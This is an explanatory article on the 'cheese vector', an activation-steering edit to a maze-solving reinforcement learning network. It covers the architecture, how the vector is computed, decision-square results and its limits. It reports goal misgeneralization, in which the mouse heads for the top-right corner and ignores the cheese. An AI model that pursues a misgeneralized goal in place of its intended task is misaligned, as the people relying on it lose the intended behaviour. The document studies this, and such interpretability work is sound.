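# The Cheese Vector: Steering a Maze-Solving Network by Subtracting Activations

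## The maze, the network and the two places it goes

The cheese vector is a list of 32,768 numbers that changes how one maze-solving neural network behaves. The network steers a cartoon mouse, and its training rewarded it whenever the mouse reached cheese. In early 2023 a small team of researchers ran the network on a picture of a maze with cheese, then on the same maze without the cheese, and recorded the numbers the network produced about halfway through its computation each time. The cheese vector is the first set of numbers minus the second. When the team subtracted it from the network's computations as the mouse moved through that maze, the mouse mostly stopped going to the cheese. The team did this without changing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Within months, members of the team had applied the same method to language models, calling it activation addition.

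Alexander Turner proposed and supervised the work and came up with the idea for the cheese vector. He ran the project as a mentor in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment research with experienced researchers. His mentees Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer shared the coding, theory and data analysis with him, and Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, wrote much of the code for reading and overwriting the network's computations. The team started from shard theory, which treats a trained agent as a set of learned influences that become active in particular contexts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal account of the experiments. Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek joined for that paper.

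The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained it in order to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

### The task and the training

Maze is one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to know whether game-playing agents learn a skill or memorise the levels they practise on, so they used a program that can generate new levels. The program generates each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same maze, so the seed also identifies the level.

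The playable part of a maze ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and solid wall fills the rest of a 25×25 grid. The program lays out the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the open squares without forming a loop, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the playable part. In the standard game it has 500 steps to find the cheese, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022).

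A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and gives a probability to each available action. Here the observation is a colour picture of the whole grid, 64×64 pixels, with nothing hidden. The network has no memory, so the probabilities depend on the current picture alone, and the game draws the mouse's move at random according to them. There are five possible moves: up, down, left, right and staying put. (The network in fact has 15 outputs, because all the Procgen games share one set of controls. In the maze three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down and seven do nothing, and the team added up the probabilities of outputs with the same effect.)

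Langosco and colleagues trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The mouse played many episodes, and after each batch the algorithm adjusted the weights so that actions that had led to more reward than expected became more probable. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of +10 and ended the episode. A discount factor of 0.999 per step made later rewards worth slightly less, so cheese 100 steps away counted for about nine tenths of its value.

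Langosco and colleagues changed the game only by keeping the cheese near the top-right corner of the maze, whereas standard Procgen can put it anywhere. They trained 15 networks, numbered 1 to 15. Network *n* learned in mazes with the cheese on a random open square among the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Each network trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took roughly 30 hours on a graphics processor.

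The cheese vector comes from the network with *n* = 5. By the end of that network's training, the mouse reached the cheese in almost every episode. Mini later trained a new network the same way, and its average reward rose to the maximum of 10 and stayed there, so too little training is a poor explanation for the original network's later behavior.

### Where the mouse goes

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the trained network no longer behaves consistently. In many mazes the mouse still fetches the cheese. In others it passes the turning that leads to the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, where the cheese would have been during training. Sometimes it does neither. In seed 0, a maze the team used often, the mouse tends to settle on the right-hand side, well below the 5×5 region where it should end up if it were simply heading for the corner. The team at first dismissed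 such mazes as exceptions but later decided that this had been a mistake. Calling the second destination "the corner" is therefore convenient but slightly inaccurate.

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. The mouse still navigates well, but to the wrong place. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when all the feedback in training is correct. The maze is a clear example, because no mouse ever earned a reward for reaching the corner without the cheese. But when the cheese always lies in the top right, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right, then look around" produce nearly the same behaviour, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

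Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of a policy's paths. Either they come from an agent pursuing some goal, or they come from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to moves without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. In a toy grid, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorised its moves and got lost from a new starting square, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. They did this calculation only for the toy grid, and the label for the maze networks is based on watching where the mouse goes.

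The term has since entered official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains it with the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and kept running to that spot after researchers moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues had built such an agent alongside their maze networks.

How badly the maze networks fail depends on *n*. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse ignores cheese placed elsewhere and walks to the corner. As the training region grows, the mouse finds the cheese more often, though Langosco and colleagues found that location kept some influence until the region was quite large. The *n* = 5 network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Measuring this takes some care, because in some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and a mouse heading for either place would pick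 it up.

Mini and colleagues therefore looked for decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge. Since the mazes have no loops, each has at most one. At that square, different actions lead towards the cheese and towards the corner, so the probabilities the network gives those two actions directly measure how strongly it tends towards each goal. The team ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 randomly seeded mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the top-right 5×5 region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time, and simple distances in the maze partly predict whether it does.

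This is a milder case of goal misgeneralisation than the name suggests, since the intended behaviour wins in most mazes. It also meets a condition in Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts a failure as one of goals only if the system could have done the intended task in the new setting. The network can get the mouse to cheese outside the corner, as its successes show, but it fails to do so in nearly three mazes out of ten.

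A single run of the mouse is a noisy thing to judge from, because the game draws each move at random. Mini proposed a picture that avoids the problem. The experimenter places the mouse on every open square in turn, runs the network once for each, and draws an arrow on each square to show which way the probabilities lean. The arrow, or net probability vector, has two components:

x = P(right) − P(left)
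y = P(up) − P(down)

Suppose that on some square the network assigns probability 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put. Then x is 0.6 and y is −0.04, so the arrow points almost exactly right. The arrows for all the squares in a maze form a vector field. In one maze they lead towards the cheese from every side, and in another they lead past it to the top right. The arrows lose some information, since one of zero length could mean that the mouse is certain to stay where it is or that left and right are equally probable. But they work well for showing what an edit to the network has done, because one can subtract the old arrows from the new ones.

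Later researchers have used mazes like these mostly to look for better training methods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the task with the special corner at the top left. In its experiments, standard training went wrong until about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, while methods that favour the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score worked with 1 per cent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a different maze game, with coloured shapes instead of cheese, to predict from an agent's training history which of two objects it will pursue.

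### Inside the network

Turner's team left the training unchanged and examined the network it produced. Mini and colleagues chose this network partly because it misgeneralizes, which gave them two competing destinations to look for inside it. The network was also too large for anyone to understand just by reading its weights, but its world was simple enough to take in at a glance, and almost anything it had learned would show up there as a trade-off between places.

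The network has 3.5 million parameters, mostly weights, and 15 convolutional layers. A forward pass is one run from the picture to the action probabilities, and the numbers the network computes at an intermediate layer during that run are the layer's activations. The weights stay the same from one picture to the next, but many of the activations change when the cheese is moved.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over grids of numbers and computes each output number from a small patch around the corresponding position. The output is therefore also a grid and keeps the rough layout of the picture. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces one grid, called a channel. The colour picture enters the network as three channels, for red, green and blue.

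The 15 layers come in three groups of five, called IMPALA blocks after the 2018 system that introduced them. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. Each block begins with one convolution, followed by a pooling step that halves the height and width of every grid by keeping only the largest number in each neighbourhood. Two residual blocks follow, each of which passes its input through two convolutions and adds the result to the original input. The three standard IMPALA blocks have 16, 32 and 32 channels. The maze network's second block has 128 channels, four times the standard number.

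| Stage | Output (channels × height × width) |
|---|---|
| Picture of the maze | 3 × 64 × 64 |
| First IMPALA block | 64 × 32 × 32 |
| Second IMPALA block | 128 × 16 × 16 |
| Third IMPALA block | 128 × 8 × 8 |
| Dense layer | 256 numbers |
| Policy output | 15 probabilities |

After the third block, the network flattens all its grids into one long list and feeds it to a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input. This is the only layer where the network can combine information from all parts of the maze at once. A final layer turns the dense layer's 256 outputs into action probabilities. A second output estimates how much reward is still to come, which is needed for training but isn't used to choose the mouse's moves.

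The team applied the cheese vector at the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block. Eight of the network's 15 convolutions come before this layer and seven come after it. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, so the cheese vector has 32,768 numbers (128 × 16 × 16).

Each activation in the edited layer still corresponds to a place in the maze. The maze's 25×25 squares map onto a 16×16 grid, so one activation corresponds to a patch about a square and a half across. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring positions, so information has not travelled far by this layer. A pixel in the top-left corner of the picture can affect 25 of the 256 positions in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect about 100. In a large maze, most activations in the layer therefore contain no information about where the cheese is, and those that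 do are close to the cheese's position on the grid.

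## Computing the vector, subtracting it, and the effect in 100 mazes

Removing the cheese from the image changes the activations at the edited layer only around where the cheese was. The cheese vector is that change, computed once with the mouse on its starting square. The team adapted the idea from earlier work on a "truth vector" in language models, and it was the first edit they tried on the network. The edit requires no training data or search for suitable values, only two extra forward passes for each maze.

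### The recipe

1. Generate a maze and put the mouse on its starting square, in the bottom-left corner. Make two pictures of this situation, one with the cheese and one without it, and keep everything else the same.
2. Run the network on each picture and record the 32,768 activations at the edited layer.
3. Subtract the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese, number by number. The result is the cheese vector for this maze.
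4. Put the cheese back and let the mouse move. At every step, run the network on the current picture as far as the edited layer, subtract the cheese vector from the activations there, and let the remaining layers turn the result into action probabilities.

The cheese stays in the picture throughout the fourth step, and the earlier layers process it as usual before the experimenter subtracts the vector. The vector stays the same as the mouse moves. Even when the mouse is on the far side of the maze, the experimenter subtracts a difference computed with the mouse in the bottom-left corner.

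The cheese affects only nearby positions at this layer, so many of the numbers in the vector are zero. At most about 12,800 can be nonzero when the cheese is in the middle of the picture, and 3,200 when it is in the top-left corner.

Mini and colleagues also give the edit as a formula. In slightly shorter notation than theirs, let A(m, c, s) stand for the activations at the edited layer when the maze has walls m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s. The cheese vector is then

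C(m, c) = A(m, c, start) − A(m, no cheese, start)

and the edited activations are

A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + α · C(m, c)

The coefficient α sets the direction and strength of the edit. A value of −1 subtracts the vector, and 0 leaves the network unchanged. A value of +1 adds the vector, which hardly changes this network's behaviour. A vector that is added to or subtracted from activations to change what a model does is called a steering vector.

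The mouse's position, s, appears in A but not in C, which is why Mini and colleagues describe the edit as a custom bias term. A convolutional layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, which is the same for every picture. As long as the mouse stays in one maze, α · C(m, c) is also a constant, and the network adds it at the same point in every forward pass. It is custom because the experimenter computes it for that maze, whereas an ordinary bias is learned during training. A convolutional layer also normally has one bias per channel, which applies at every position on the grid, while the cheese vector can have a different number at each position.

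Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two activations instead of 32,768. With the mouse at the start, they are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). When the mouse reaches the top-right corner of the same maze, the unedited activations would be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the later layers compute the next move from that pair.

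At the starting square, the same subtraction has a predictable result. The activations with cheese are (1, 3), and subtracting (1, 1) leaves (0, 2), which is exactly what the network computes without cheese. The probabilities for the first move must therefore match those in a maze without cheese. Anywhere else, the activations also reflect the mouse's new position and nothing guarantees a match, so the experiment is informative only after the mouse leaves its starting square. The network might never produce the pair (−1, −1) by itself. Its later layers weren't trained on inputs shifted by a constant, and Mini and colleagues were surprised that the network still behaved coherently.

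### Two mazes before and after

The maze with seed 54 is small, 7×7 squares, with the cheese towards the bottom right. The unedited network's arrows lead the mouse to the cheese. After the team subtracted the cheese vector, the arrows no longer led there, and the mouse basically ignored the cheese. The maze has 31 open squares, and each square's arrow comes from a separate forward pass. The team subtracted the same vector in every pass, although the arithmetic guarantees the result only for the arrow on the starting square.

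The team also drew the new arrows minus the old ones. These difference arrows show the direction in which the edit pushed the mouse, while only the new arrows show where the mouse now goes. In seed 54 the difference arrows point away from the cheese, which is easy to misread as the mouse running away from it. Suppose that on the square just left of some cheese, the mouse goes right with probability 0.9 before the edit and 0.5 after it, and that up and down share the rest equally both times. The difference arrow has x = −0.4 and y = 0, so it points left, away from the cheese, even though right is still the most probable move.

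In another maze, the unedited mouse seems drawn to two places. It goes to the cheese when the cheese is close, and otherwise takes a path towards the top right, stopping short of the corner. With the cheese vector subtracted, it ignores the cheese and goes to the right-hand side. This result is more typical of the network than seed 54, since the edit removes one of two attractions and the mouse follows the other.

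### The measurement at the decision square

Pictures of single mazes might be unrepresentative, so the team measured the effect across the mazes with seeds 0 to 99. They compared the action probabilities with and without the edit at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

The median probability of moving towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose substantially, to nearly 1 in many mazes. The probabilities of the other actions, such as staying put or going back towards the start, barely changed.

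The corner-ward action gained nearly all the probability that the cheese-ward action lost. If the edit had made the mouse miss the cheese by freezing it in place or scrambling its decisions, the other actions would have gained probability. The cheese-ward probability of 0.03 is also too low for confusion to explain, because a mouse choosing uniformly among its five moves would still head for the cheese with probability 0.2.

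The median does not obscure a group of mazes in which the edit had the opposite effect. The team plotted the probability of the cheese-ward action in each maze before the edit against its probability afterwards. It rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, by 0.005. A few others had even smaller increases, which the team attributed to noise.

The sample may be a little smaller and easier than "100 mazes" suggests. Some of the seeds from 0 to 99 presumably produce mazes with no decision square, which can't contribute a probability. In other mazes the decision square could be the starting square, where the subtraction reproduces the no-cheese probabilities by construction. The team also chose the layer by trying the subtraction at every available layer and keeping one where the effect looked interesting, which tends to exaggerate the effect. These issues could not plausibly produce a fall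 from 0.81 to 0.03, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

### Random numbers and other coefficients

The team worried that they might just be damaging the network, and that almost any change of this size would make the mouse lose interest in the cheese. As a control, they added random numbers of about the same magnitude as those in the cheese vector at the same layer. The policy's arrows became short and pointed in scattered directions, and they no longer formed a route to the cheese or anywhere else.

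So a change of this size is easily large enough to wreck the mouse's navigation, yet subtracting the cheese vector leaves navigation intact. This is good evidence that the subtraction doesn't work by general damage. The random-number control is imprecise, though. The team presented it as a picture of a single maze, without a median to compare with the 0.03. And if the random numbers covered the whole layer, they disturbed the activations for every part of the maze, whereas the cheese vector is zero far from the cheese. A closer control would shuffle the cheese vector's own numbers among the channels at each position, which would keep the size and location of the disturbance the same and change only the pattern across channels.

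Mini and colleagues also tried coefficients other than −1, but tuning made no appreciable difference, and simple subtraction worked best. −1 is the only value at which the edit exactly reproduces the no-cheese activations at the starting square. The main result therefore doesn't depend on a coefficient fitted to the test mazes.

Later work on steering small navigation policies has usually used more complex methods. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a gridworld with two routes to one goal and tries to make a policy trained only to reach the goal prefer one route, without retraining it. To adapt existing contrastive methods to this task, its experiments collect activations from every step of many successful runs, treating those from runs along the wanted route as positive examples and those from runs along the other route as negative. The experiments also include a random-activation baseline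 and choose the strength of each edit using separate validation data.

The maze team needed only two pictures because they could delete the cheese and keep everything else identical, which left no other differences to average out. Comparing runs along two different routes takes many examples, because the runs differ in much besides the preference for a route, including where the agent is at each step. The cheese vector is therefore an unusually clean case, and a preference that doesn't correspond to a single object in the picture would be harder to capture this way.

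### The other 14 networks

All these results come from the *n* = 5 network, the only one the team had examined by then. Turner had avoided looking at results from the other 14, which were trained with smaller or larger regions for the cheese, in order to make predictions about them first.

Before running the test, Turner put 80 per cent on the cheese vector "visibly, obviously" working on at least 7 of the 14. The criterion was roughly that in a maze where the mouse goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector should substantially reduce the number of arrows that point to the cheese. The outcome was better than the forecast. The method worked on every network from *n* = 2 upwards, with some doubt about *n* = 2, and for *n* = 1 the question hardly arises. The cases that Turner describes individually differ quite a lot:

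| Network | Mouse without the edit | Mouse with its cheese vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | Never goes out of its way for cheese | No cheese-seeking to remove |
| *n* = 2 | Only rarely moves towards cheese | In seed 16, turns away from the cheese on one neighbouring square |
| *n* = 7 | Heads for the cheese in seed 0 | Arrows in seed 0 point away from the cheese |
| *n* = 14 | Heads for the cheese from right across the maze | Weakly avoids the cheese |

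Turner says the method works "vacuously" on the *n* = 1 network, which heads for the corner wherever the cheese is. Mini and colleagues left both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 out of their behavioural statistics because neither network pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. Dropping both from this count leaves 12 successes, still well above 7.

Turner calls the *n* = 14 result "less clean" and suggests that a smaller coefficient might suit this network better. That would make sense if subtracting the full vector makes the network mildly avoid the cheese instead of ignoring it. The finding that tuning the coefficient makes no difference may therefore hold only for the *n* = 5 network. The networks also respond differently to adding the vector, which did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0 for the *n* = 6 network.

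Still, *n* = 14 is probably the most useful case in the table, because it suggests that the method works even when the mouse isn't undecided between two destinations. The *n* = 5 mouse is often undecided between the cheese and the corner, so any small change to its activations might redirect it. The *n* = 14 mouse goes to the cheese from the other side of the maze, and subtracting the vector stops that too.

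However, the evidence for the other networks is much weaker than for *n* = 5. Turner both made the prediction and judged its success, by looking at arrows against a criterion introduced with the words "something like". The team's published notebook could load a different network and redraw the arrows, but its charts of decision-square probabilities still used stored data from the *n* = 5 network. The other 14 networks therefore have no figures comparable to the fall from 0.81 to 0.03. The networks also share one architecture, one game and one training algorithm. Their agreement is evidence that the result doesn't depend on where the cheese was during training, but it doesn't show what would happen with a different kind of network.

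### From one move to a whole run

The main measurement scores one action on one square. Most people would want to know how often the mouse reaches the cheese when the cheese vector is subtracted, but nobody appears to have published that figure.

*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a questionnaire the team published before the findings, asked readers how likely it was that an edit could cut the mouse's rate of reaching the cheese by 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent. The edit was not allowed to cut the rate of reaching the top-right corner by more than a quarter, in mazes with a decision square. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 doesn't answer that question, because it is a fall in the median probability of a single move. It is a cut of 96 per cent, and a cut that large in the rate of reaching the cheese would clear three of the four thresholds.

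The probability that the mouse reaches the cheese could be higher or lower than the probability that it takes the cheese turning on a single visit to the decision square. The mouse must pass through that square to reach the cheese, but it may do so more than once. If the probability of taking the turning is 0.03 on each visit, a mouse that visits 20 times has a 46 per cent chance of taking it at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). That many visits are unlikely where the edited arrows lead firmly to the corner, but they could add up in a maze where the mouse wanders back and forth. However, a mouse that takes the turning may well turn round before it gets to the cheese, because the experimenter keeps subtracting the vector at every step.

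A success rate over all mazes would also stay well above zero even if the edit worked perfectly, because in mazes without a decision square the mouse walks into the cheese on its way to the corner. A useful figure would have to exclude those mazes or compare the edited mouse with one in a maze without cheese.

Mini and colleagues have a measure that covers an entire route. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the shortest path to a given square, which makes long and short paths comparable. They used it to test a different intervention, in which they set activations by hand to send the mouse to a chosen place. It would also work for the cheese vector, with the cheese's square as the target.

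The closest thing to a whole-run result on this network also comes from another edit. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project, examines channel 121 of the network's last convolutional layer, well after the layer where the cheese vector is subtracted. On the decision squares of 25×25 mazes with cheese outside the top-right region, the mouse went up about 95 per cent of the time when the channel's activations summed to more than 30, and it usually missed the cheese as a result.

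The student then set the whole channel to zero and ran the mouse in 1,000 15×15 mazes, all with cheese in the bottom-right corner, so going up was usually a mistake. The edited mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them and the unedited mouse in 40 per cent. In 15.7 per cent of the mazes only the edited mouse found it, and in 3.5 per cent only the unedited one did.

So a channel whose high values almost always go with one particular move changed the outcome of whole runs by 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the 95 per cent comes from larger mazes and only from squares where the channel was very active. The final layers also draw on many other channels, which can make up for the loss of one. The cheese vector changes all the cheese-related activations at its layer together, so its effect over whole runs may well be much larger. But the 0.03 is not an estimate of how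 many runs would end at the cheese.

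## Why subtraction hides the cheese and addition does little

When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector makes terms cancel, leaving the no-cheese activations. If this happened on every square, the team would have shown only that the mouse doesn't go to cheese when the maze has none. The team raised this objection themselves and answered that the terms cancel only on the starting square.

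That answer is correct, but it doesn't cover how much the edited activations differ from the no-cheese activations once the mouse has moved. In a large maze the two can be exactly equal for part of the mouse's route, and elsewhere they differ at only some of the positions that the cheese affects. The derivation below isn't in the team's write-ups, but it relies only on their formula for the edit and what they report about the layer.

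### What the subtraction leaves behind

Keep the walls and the cheese fixed, and let D(s) be the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is at s:

D(s) = A(m, c, s) − A(m, no cheese, s)

The cheese vector is D(start). Subtracting it when the mouse is at s gives

A(m, c, s) − D(start) = A(m, no cheese, s) + [D(s) − D(start)]

The edited activations are therefore the no-cheese activations plus an error, D(s) − D(start). The error is zero on the starting square, and elsewhere it depends on how much the mouse's position changes the effect of the cheese.

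The convolutions limit where that can happen. An object in the middle of the picture can affect a window of about 10×10 positions in each channel's 16×16 grid. Outside the cheese's window, D is zero regardless of where the mouse is. Inside it, an activation can contribute to the error only if it also lies in the window around the mouse's current square or the one around its starting square. Otherwise the mouse doesn't affect that activation in either picture, so the two differences cancel.

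Two windows 10 positions wide overlap only if their centres are less than 10 positions apart both horizontally and vertically. One position covers 25/16 ≈ 1.56 maze squares, and 10 positions cover 15.6. So the mouse and the cheese share activations only when they are within roughly 15 squares of each other on both axes. (The limit could be off by a couple of squares, because maze squares and grid positions don't line up.)

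Suppose the maze fills the whole 25×25 grid, the mouse starts in column 1 of row 1, and the cheese is in column 21 of row 5. The cheese is 20 columns from the start, so the mouse has no effect on the vector. While the mouse is in columns 1 to 5 or rows 21 to 25, it is more than 15 squares from the cheese on at least one axis, and subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations the network would have without the cheese. Those columns and rows cover 225 of the grid's 625 squares, including walls.

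When the mouse is closer to the cheese, the error is still confined to the positions where their windows overlap. If the cheese is in the middle of the picture and the mouse is 8 columns and 8 rows away, their windows are about 5 positions apart on each axis and share about 5×5 = 25 of the cheese's 100 positions. The window around the starting square, 12 columns and 12 rows away, overlaps at most about five more of them. The subtraction is exact at the other 70. If the cheese is close to the starting square, some error can remain however far the mouse travels, because the vector includes the combined effect of the cheese and a mouse at the starting square.

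This arithmetic shows where the error can occur but not how large it is. A convolution computes a weighted sum, so by itself it would add the effects of the mouse and the cheese, and D(s) would be the same everywhere. The interaction comes from the steps between convolutions, including pooling and the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone.

For example, suppose a number going into a ReLU is −0.2 without cheese and 0.4 with it. The ReLU turns these into 0 and 0.4, so the cheese makes a difference of 0.4. Now suppose that a nearby mouse adds 0.5 to both inputs. They become 0.3 and 0.9, which the ReLU doesn't change, so the cheese makes a difference of 0.6. Subtracting the vector computed in the first situation from the activations in the second would remove 0.4 of that 0.6, leaving a third of the cheese's effect.

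So the objection is partly right. When the mouse is far from the cheese, the edit often amounts to deleting the cheese by arithmetic. The result is surprising when the mouse is near the cheese, and in small mazes, where the mouse is never far enough away for the guarantee to apply.

### Hiding the cheese in one place

The team first hypothesized that the vector captured a "global cheese motivation", a general tendency to seek cheese that they could turn down by subtracting the vector or up by adding it. Such a vector should work in any maze, but the vector from seed 0 had no effect when the team applied it in seed 3.

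Grietzer then proposed that the vector contains the information that there is cheese at a particular position in the picture, and that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese there. This hypothesis, unlike the global one, predicts that a vector should transfer to another maze as long as the cheese is in the same position. Seeds 0 and 795 have different walls and wall colours, but their cheese is in the same position on the left of the picture, and seed 0's vector worked in seed 795. Vectors often transferred even when the cheese was up to two squares away, horizontally and vertically.

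Transferring a vector to another maze is a harder test than subtracting it in its own maze. In seed 795, the error is D(s) for that maze minus D(start) for seed 0, so any effect of the walls around the cheese no longer cancels. Mini and colleagues conclude that the vector depends on where the cheese is and not on where the walls are, which seems right as a first approximation. The two-square tolerance is also roughly what one would expect, since two squares span only about 1.3 positions on the coarse grid.

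The evidence is thin, though. The mouse in seed 795 was only weakly attracted to the cheese, so there wasn't much attraction to remove. Seed 3 is a 5×5 maze surrounded by solid wall, and seed 0's vector may well have been removing cheese from a spot inside that wall. The hiding hypothesis predicts a failure there, but so does the idea that a vector works only with its own maze's walls. A better test would use many pairs of large mazes and move the cheese one square at a time to find the distance at which transfer stops. The team describes transfer with words like "often" and "usually" but gives no success rate.

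If the subtraction hides the cheese completely, the edited mouse should behave like an unedited mouse in the same maze with the cheese removed. The team drew the arrows for both mice in several mazes. The two sets were practically identical in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7.

Seed 7 is also a 5×5 maze, and the derivation above suggests why a maze that small could be an exception. The mouse can never be more than four squares from the cheese on either axis, which is less than three positions on the grid, so more than half of the positions that the cheese affects always respond to the mouse too. A single maze can't establish that size is the reason. Seed 54 is only slightly larger (7×7), and subtraction stopped the mouse from going to the cheese there. But that comparison was with the unedited mouse, which is an easier standard than matching a maze without cheese.

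If D(start) is larger than D(s), the subtraction removes more than the cheese contributed, and the later layers receive lower numbers than an empty square would produce. This might be why the mouse in the *n* = 14 network weakly avoids the cheese after the full subtraction. Hiding the cheese can't explain this alone, because the mouse would have to detect the cheese to avoid it.

The team's wording of their conclusion changed over time. In March 2023 they wrote that subtraction does not make the policy act as if it can't see the cheese, though it often comes close. In the appendix to their October paper, Mini and colleagues headed the same discussion with the claim that subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location". They also called hiding "an important approximation" and "not the whole story".

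Both versions show the same four mazes (seeds 0, 7, 12 and 795), so the firmer wording doesn't come from new examples. The versions are also closer than they sound, since the team denied an exact equivalence in March and claimed an approximate one in October. The October wording is more useful because it describes what the edit mostly does. It's unclear how good the approximation is. One test would be to remove the cheese from the 100 mazes in which subtraction cut the median probability of the cheese-ward move to 0.03, and check whether the same move is about as unlikely. The team doesn't report that comparison.

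### Adding the vector

Adding the vector should roughly double the cheese's effect:

A(m, c, s) + D(start) = A(m, no cheese, s) + D(s) + D(start)

Adding the vector to the *n* = 5 network's activations hardly changed the decision-square probabilities. If the vector were a global cheese motivation, adding it should make the mouse go to the cheese more often. This result and the vector's failure to transfer from seed 0 to seed 3 are the main evidence against the global hypothesis.

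Grietzer's hypothesis offers an explanation for why adding the vector does little. Adding it strengthens the signal to later layers that there is cheese at a certain spot, but those layers already had that information. The response has saturated, so a stronger signal no longer has a stronger effect.

Some of the asymmetry must arise because the probability of the move toward the cheese had little room to rise. Its median was already 0.81, so from there it could fall by 0.81 but rise by only 0.19. This doesn't explain why adding the vector also made little difference in mazes where the unedited mouse tends to pass the cheese by, since the probability had plenty of room to rise there.

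In those mazes the problem may be where the cheese is, rather than how strongly the network detects it. Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Adding the vector strengthens the signal at the cheese's position but doesn't change the distances, so it makes sense that the mouse still ignores distant cheese.

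It is harder to establish whether the response saturates. In channel 55, which tracks the cheese's position, activations are around 0.6 at the cheese and usually around −0.2 elsewhere, so the vector's value at the cheese should be about 0.8. Subtracting the vector lowers the activation there to about −0.2, and adding it raises the activation to about 1.4.

The response flattens out at the bottom because the next residual block begins with a ReLU, which turns −0.2 into zero and would do the same to −1 or −5. This may partly explain why coefficients other than −1 made so little difference. Negative values still get through, however, in the original input that the block adds back at the end. The ReLU has no upper limit and lets 1.4 through unchanged, so any saturation at the top must arise later in the network, and nobody seems to have found where.

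Doubling the signal is also a fairly mild test. The team drew the mouse to empty squares by raising a single activation in channel 55 to about 5.5, roughly nine times its normal value at the cheese. They chose this value because it worked better than a normal one, so the later layers do respond to values above the normal 0.6 in this channel, at least on a square with no cheese. But when Mini and colleagues raised an activation in all eleven cheese-tracking channels at once, the best setting they found was only 1.0. The large value in channel 55 seems to have made up for the missing signal in the other channels, and when all eleven signal cheese together, going far beyond the normal strength doesn't seem to help. This supports the saturation account only indirectly, because these edits create a signal rather than double an existing one.

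Saturation is probably not a general property of these networks either. Adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in the *n* = 6 network, in the one maze that Turner mentions. The cheese always looked the same during training, so no network ever received a doubled signal or was rewarded for responding to one in a particular way. Two networks that behave similarly on ordinary mazes could therefore respond quite differently to a doubled signal.

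In connection with another of the team's vectors, a reader of their posts suggested investigating this by adding the vector in small steps and recording how each later layer's output changes. If a layer's output stopped growing in proportion to the coefficient, that would show where the response flattens.

### Switching features on and off in other maze solvers

Later studies of maze-solving models disagree on whether it is easier to switch a feature on or off. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found that switching features on works better, which seems to be the reverse of what happened with the cheese vector. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes written as text. The text lists the connections between neighbouring squares, and the model has to continue it with the shortest path.

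Spies and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a larger set of mostly inactive features, to find features that represent particular connections. They added a connection that wasn't in the maze by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed an existing one by setting its feature to zero. They tested each feature on 200 examples and counted how often the model chose a path that fitted the altered maze. Adding connections succeeded more often than removing them.

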